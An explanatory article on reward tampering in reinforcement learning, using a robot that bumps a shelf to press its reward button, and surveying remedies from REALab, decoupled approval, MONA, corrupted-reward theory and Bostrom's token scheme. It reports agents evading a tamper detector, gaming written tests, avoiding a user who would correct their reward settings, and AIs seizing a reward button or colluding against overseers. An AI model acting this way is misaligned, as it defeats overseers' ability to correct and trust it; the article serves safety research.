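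Testing such an argument requires measurements of real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, so that researchers can compare and test what have mostly been qualitative arguments. If *Physics of RL* is right that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, a developer who adds environments to make a model more generally capable may also increase its reward-seeking. The o3 result fits this prediction but does not test it, because the researchers compared early and late versions from one run. A proper test would train copies of the same model for the same length of time, some on few environments and others on many, then compare how strongly each copy favors what its grader rewards.

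## What stops an agent from pressing its own button?

The easiest way to keep the robot from pressing its reward button is to move the button from its head to a spot high on a wall. The shelf can't press it there, and a robot that learns only from rewards it has received will probably never find out what the button does. Other remedies leave the button within reach and change how the robot learns from a press or what it tries to maximise.

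### Moving, guarding or hiding the button

Distance protects the button because a learner without foresight first has to press it by accident. At the shelf, a random pair of actions presses it once in 16 tries. If pressing it took eight particular actions in a row, random actions would succeed about once in 65,000 tries. Kumar and colleagues saw this effect in REALab, their simulated room with the apples and the reward blocks. When they put the blocks too far from the apples, the agent did not explore enough to learn that it could tamper.

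The button's distance from the robot should be measured in actions rather than metres. A robot that chooses between whole errands, such as "search the next room", might reach the wall button in a single choice. The task can also bring the robot to the button. Kumar and colleagues note that tampering is easier to avoid when a task involves moving objects than when it requires talking to the person who gives the feedback. A robot can't bump a button that the trainer keeps in a pocket, but if it talks to the trainer, it could still mislead or threaten them into pressing it. Everitt and colleagues (2021) do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

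A trainer could also collect all the data first and train the robot before it acts. The robot's actions can't influence feedback that already exists. But Kumar and colleagues expect realistic systems to alternate between acting, collecting data and learning, which lets the agent's actions influence the feedback again.

Another option is to leave the button in place and punish illegitimate presses. Penalising each press restored work on the task in Metoyer's puzzles, where software could count every press. Tampering is usually harder to recognise. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to detect it in REALab. The detector caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent that lost reward whenever the detector suspected tampering. This agent learned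 to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector stopping it. The detector had learned from agents that had no reason to evade it. A simpler use for a detector is to decide whether to deploy a finished agent, but this also fails if the agent has learned to evade it during training.

The trainer could also hide the button. In the email example from *Reward button alignment*, people pause the AI after each email, choose a score and give the AI that score as it resumes. The robot's trainer could freeze the robot after each delivery in the same way, but would still be rewarding whatever looks like a good delivery. Byrnes expects an AI trained this way to learn to value seeming to complete the task, and to learn that getting caught, rather than misbehaving, is bad.

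One reader suggested that the AI might form stable values while the button was hidden and then ignore the button after finding it. The same reader admitted that the AI might press it instead. Similarly, students whose teacher punishes cheating may come to believe that cheating is wrong, or they may wait to cheat until the teacher leaves the room.

### Why a single signal cannot correct itself

Suppose the robot has received a reward of 1 for delivering a block and a reward of 1 under the shelf. Nothing in the two numbers tells it which one is false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built a model of this problem. Every state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), which the agent never sees, and an observed reward

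R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The corruption function C_s converts the true reward in state s into the reward the agent observes. When the robot stands beside the trainer with a block, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. When the robot is under the shelf, C_s turns every true reward into 1. An agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for the world it is in. Because the agent doesn't know which world that is, the model evaluates it by its highest regret across the possible worlds.

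If any true reward function and any corruption of it are possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. Learning doesn't help, because any rewards the robot has seen also fit a world in which the trainer wants it under the shelf and the rewards for blocks are false.

The researchers then made the problem much easier by assuming that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. They considered one agent that maximises the observed reward and another that treats it only as evidence about the true reward. In the worst worlds that meet these assumptions, both agents have an average regret of 1 − 1/|S| per step, where |S| is the number of states and regret cannot exceed 1. With 25 states, that is 0.96. The agent that treats reward as evidence fails because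 it settles on one observed reward value as the best sign of a high true reward, and that value may appear in a corrupt state.

More sources of information can help. As an invented example, suppose the robot can ask by radio what any place is worth, and that at most one place distorts the answers it hears there. It hears that the shelf is worth 1 when it asks from under the shelf, but 0 when it asks from beside the trainer. One of the two places must be distorting the answers, but the robot can't tell which. If it then asks from the doorway and hears 0 again, it can conclude that the shelf is worth 0, because a value of 1 would mean that both the doorway and the trainer's spot distort the answers.

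Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that the average regret of the agent that reasons about true reward shrinks to zero if it can learn about each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, so that uncorrupted states always outnumber corrupt ones. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns about each state only while in that state, so it can't meet this condition unless its rewards are never corrupt. Careful human evaluations that the agent receives once it is back in the laboratory could meet it. Watching an expert often can't, because an expert's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

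The limit on q is the assumption most likely to fail. It is reasonable for a sensor that malfunctions in only a few places. But if the robot has misled its trainer, the trainer will give the same false answer wherever the robot asks, so every vote will be for that answer.

When an agent has no second source of information about its reward, it can limit the damage by not maximising reward. A *quantilising* agent finds all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, picks one at random and stays there. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (2017) tested this on a grid where goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Q-learning got an average observed reward of 0.92 and an average true reward of 0.01. The quantilising agents got about the same observed reward and a true reward between 0.67 and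 0.77, depending on the threshold. Their results varied widely between runs, presumably because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed on it. The method needs many legitimate ways to earn reward, because a robot that knows only fetching and bumping the shelf will choose to bump the shelf half the time.

### Asking about one action while taking another

The shelf misleads the robot because the reward for bumping arrives while the robot is bumping. Uesato and colleagues use a method called *decoupled approval* to separate the reward from the action being performed. At each step the robot draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one and asks the trainer about the other, and the trainer's answer changes only the probability of the action the robot asked about. The trainer scores an action by its long-term consequences, so the robot can favour the actions with the highest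 scores and ignore later rewards.

In an invented example, the trainer gives the robot a score of 1 for fetching and 0 for bumping, but each bump adds 10 to the next score to arrive. The robot currently fetches half the time and bumps half the time.

| The robot asks about | Score if it bumps | Score if it fetches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumping | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Fetching | 11 | 1 | 6 |

A standard learner always gets feedback on the action it is taking, so it scores bumping at 10 and fetching at 1. The decoupled robot scores bumping at 5 and fetching at 6. The false points raise both averages equally, so fetching keeps its lead of 1.

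The proof works the same way. Let δ(s, k) be the trainer's score for action k in state s, and let c be the false points that the action actually taken adds. The policy gives k a probability π(k | s), and ∇log π(k | s) is the change to the policy that makes k more likely. The average update is then

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k | s)]

The product on the right splits in two because the robot chose its two actions independently. Its last factor is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so an increase for one action has to come from the others. The whole product is therefore zero, which leaves only the trainer's real scores.

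Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab. Small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 but ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the reward the agent read ever differed from the correct one by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from the detector | 84% | 1.2 |
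| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on a reward it could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidental knocks. The best decoupled agent matched that rate. But most of the improvement over standard learning came from approval alone. An agent that maximizes only its next score has no reason to go to the blocks, and the ordinary approval agents tampered only when the blocks lay on their way to the apples. All the approval agents had an unusually good trainer, a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human trainer would have to judge actions that the robot never took, and would make mistakes.

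The proof assumes that tampering raises every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because it rules out what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only for questions about themselves. For example, the robot might bump the shelf in a way that convinces the trainer that bumping is useful, so that a bump adds 10 points only when the robot asks about bumping. If the robot bumps on half of its steps, bumping averages 5 points and fetching averages 1, so training favours bumping. If it bumps on fewer than 10% of its steps, bumping averages less than 1 and training favours fetching. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can tolerate self-aggrandising actions if they are rare enough, but they have not proved it.

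Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, kept the short-sighted learner and the far-sighted trainer but dropped the separate question. Their agent maximises its immediate reward plus the trainer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The trainer makes this estimate without seeing how the action turned out. In one test, a camera watches a grid where the agent should score with one block. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to block the camera's view and score twice, while MONA did not. In another test, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did much better on tests the researchers had held back.

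This would only partly break the robot's habit. Backing away from the shelf brings no reward by itself, so a short-sighted robot would not learn to back away in order to bump it again. But a robot one step from the shelf would still roll forward, because that action is rewarded at once. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can't prevent tampering that takes one step, and that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. The agent also won't learn good strategies that the trainer fails to recognise, so they do not recommend the method for today's systems.

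### Judging plans by the present reward function

A robot that plans ahead could foresee that it will get more reward if it changes the rule for awarding it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that such an agent should judge every future by the reward function it has now. In the notation of the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, a standard agent at time k maximises

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

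where S and Θ are again the state of the world and the reward function's settings, and m is the final step. Schmidhuber's agent instead maximises

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

Suppose the settings give 1 for a block and 0 for sitting under the shelf. The standard robot gains by changing the 0 to 1. Schmidhuber's robot has no such reason to change the settings, because it judges the future by its present settings, which give sitting under the shelf a value of 0.

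If the robot foresees that new reward settings would change its later behaviour, though, it has a reason to keep the old ones, even when the trainer is trying to correct a mistake. Everitt and colleagues show this in their grid of rocks and diamonds, where the settings wrongly reward rocks until the agent visits the user, which corrects them. An agent that takes its own future changes into account avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if it would always follow its present settings neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds. However, it also won't protect its settings from accidental changes.

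For the agent that ignores future changes, the guarantee requires that the settings affect the world only through the agent's own actions, and that the reward for a state not depend on what the settings are when the agent gets there. For an agent that takes future changes into account, the settings must also reveal nothing about how the world works. The first condition seems the most likely to fail. If a trainer can read a robot's settings and treats it better when they are friendly, the robot has a reason to change them just to get better treatment.

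None of this helps if the present function is "1 if the button is down", because a future spent under the shelf with the button down still scores 1. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine Schmidhuber's idea with Hibbard's, so that the function scores the robot's model of the world. Someone then has to write or train a function that does this correctly.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the principle into a working algorithm for agents that learn. The agent first trains a reward model on experience that contains no tampering. When a later reward differs from the model's prediction, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both copies with its current reward model and value estimates, and discards the new experience if the copy trained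 with it scores lower.

The first bump would trigger this check, because the robot's model predicts a reward of 0 under the shelf and the robot receives 1. The copy that learns from the bump starts heading for the shelf. The present model predicts no reward there, so that copy scores lower than the one that keeps fetching, and the robot never learns from the bump.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds and on three simulated robots. One robot was an arm with a hidden button that gave a single bonus of 50 if the arm stayed in a small region for 15 frames in a row. In all seven tasks, the ordinary learners exploited the flaw, while the new method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. On the robots, it also did much better than an agent that stopped learning after the initial training, so the check did not prevent useful learning.

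Their guarantee depends on how accurate the scores are. If each copy's score is within ε of its true return, the agent will reject any experience that would make its true return worse by more than 2ε. For the arm, random movements provided clean training data because they were unlikely to trigger the bonus. For the grid worlds, the researchers had to build a version of each without the flaw. The robot under the shelf could fail because if the shelf presses the button during the first week of training, the reward model will learn that shelves are good. The experiments also mostly scored the copies using the simulator's exact rules of motion, whereas a household robot would have to learn those rules.

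### Treating reward as evidence

The robot could treat each reward as a clue to what the trainer wants, instead of trusting its present reward function. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, found that this is not enough by itself. In their example, an agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing a chess game is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth 1. It can choose a neutral position, which is worth 0 either way, or lose on purpose and rig its sensor to show a reward of 1. The agent chooses to lose and rig the sensor because it would conclude from seeing a 1 that people had wanted it to lose, and so it expects this option to be worth 1.

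Their solution is to restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent keeps two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s, and C(r | s) is the probability that r is what the state is really worth. It may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action could lead to. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the trainer wants a block and a 10% chance that the trainer wants it under the shelf. If it delivers a block, it expects a reward with probability 0.8, so the two beliefs match. Under the shelf it is certain to observe a reward, but thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that it deserves one, so the rule forbids the bump.

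Everitt and Hutter prove that under this rule the value of an action a becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where the sum runs over the possible states s and the possible goals u, B(s | a) is the chance that the action leads to s, and C(u) is the agent's present belief in goal u. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula. The agent can still learn from the rewards it gets, but it can no longer choose an action because it expects the reward to point to an easier goal. In the chess example, the rule forbids the rigged sensor. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

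They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, some of which falsified the reward. An ordinary agent always chose a state that showed it the maximum reward. The restricted agent based its beliefs about the goal on two states known to be honest, and under most settings the rule then let it choose only honest states.

The weakest assumption is that observed rewards are exactly right unless the agent deliberately interferes. The robot's accidental bump violates it, and so does a trainer who sometimes forgets to give a reward. If the trainer misses 5% of good deliveries, the robot expects a reward with probability 0.76 but still believes it deserves one with probability 0.8. Because these probabilities differ, the rule forbids the robot to deliver blocks. Everitt and Hutter don't say how close the two probabilities must be. Their proof also covers only one action followed by one reward, whereas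 the robot acts repeatedly.

An agent that reasons about a hidden goal also needs a rule for how feedback relates to that goal. Everitt and colleagues point out in a 2021 paper that the agent can't learn this rule from experience, since it never observes the goal, so the designer has to supply it. If the rule doesn't allow for feedback that the agent has corrupted, the agent will draw the wrong conclusion from it. Even with a perfect rule, the agent would have a reason to get more information about what the trainer wants, and might interrogate the trainer by force.

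### Using the button on purpose

Every remedy so far is meant to keep the robot from caring about the button. *Reward button alignment* examines the opposite plan, in which people make an AI want the button pressed and then offer presses in exchange for work. Byrnes imagines giving such an AI an account containing $100,000 and promising a press if the AI's owner can later withdraw $1 billion from it. The owner would wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing the button, and use that time to check for crimes and other tricks. This requires only competent lawyers and accountants, not special skill at supervising AI.

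Byrnes calls it a terrible plan because he expects a capable enough AI to seize the button. He thinks it is slightly less bad as a temporary measure, with people pressing the button to reward the AI for working out a safer design. But the AI might produce a design that is convincing and wrong. People could have two copies of the AI debate the design and reward the more persuasive one, but both copies would gain from cooperating to seize the buttons. A more hopeful commenter suggested that reward-seeking AIs might be easier to manage for a while than AIs that scheme for long-term goals, especially if the reward-seeking AIs care only about reward in the current task.

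Byrnes also discusses a proposal from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a reward that an AI can't counterfeit. The designers generate secret strings of numbers before they build the AI, then design it to value receiving them. The AI can't guess the strings, so it gains nothing by wireheading. People hand out the strings one at a time as long as the AI cooperates, and destroy the rest if it tries to take them.

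Bostrom adds a cap on the total value of these tokens. The first token provides 99% of the maximum value the AI could get, the next provides 99% of what is left, and so on. Suppose that cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next token, and rebelling carries at least a 2% risk. If a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, rebelling is worth at most 0.98 of the maximum, even if success brings every remaining token. Cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, from the next token alone, so the AI cooperates, though only by a narrow margin.

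The margin depends on the two risks, and greater capability favors rebellion by making it less likely to fail. Bostrom notes that the AI may not trust its operator to deliver. If it sees a 3% risk of losing the next token even when it cooperates, cooperating is worth at most 0.97. If its attempts to seize tokens have also come to fail only 1% of the time, rebelling is worth at least 0.9801, so it rebels. The trainer with the reward button faces the same problem, since the robot may get better at taking the button while the trainer stays as forgetful as before.

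The scheme also requires people to judge whether the AI's work is really in their interest, which gets harder as the work goes beyond what they understand. Byrnes doubts that designers could build in the fixed desire for tokens that Bostrom describes, though he thinks they could train an AI to want them. He expects that even requiring several people to agree before releasing a token would be only a small improvement over a button on the wall.
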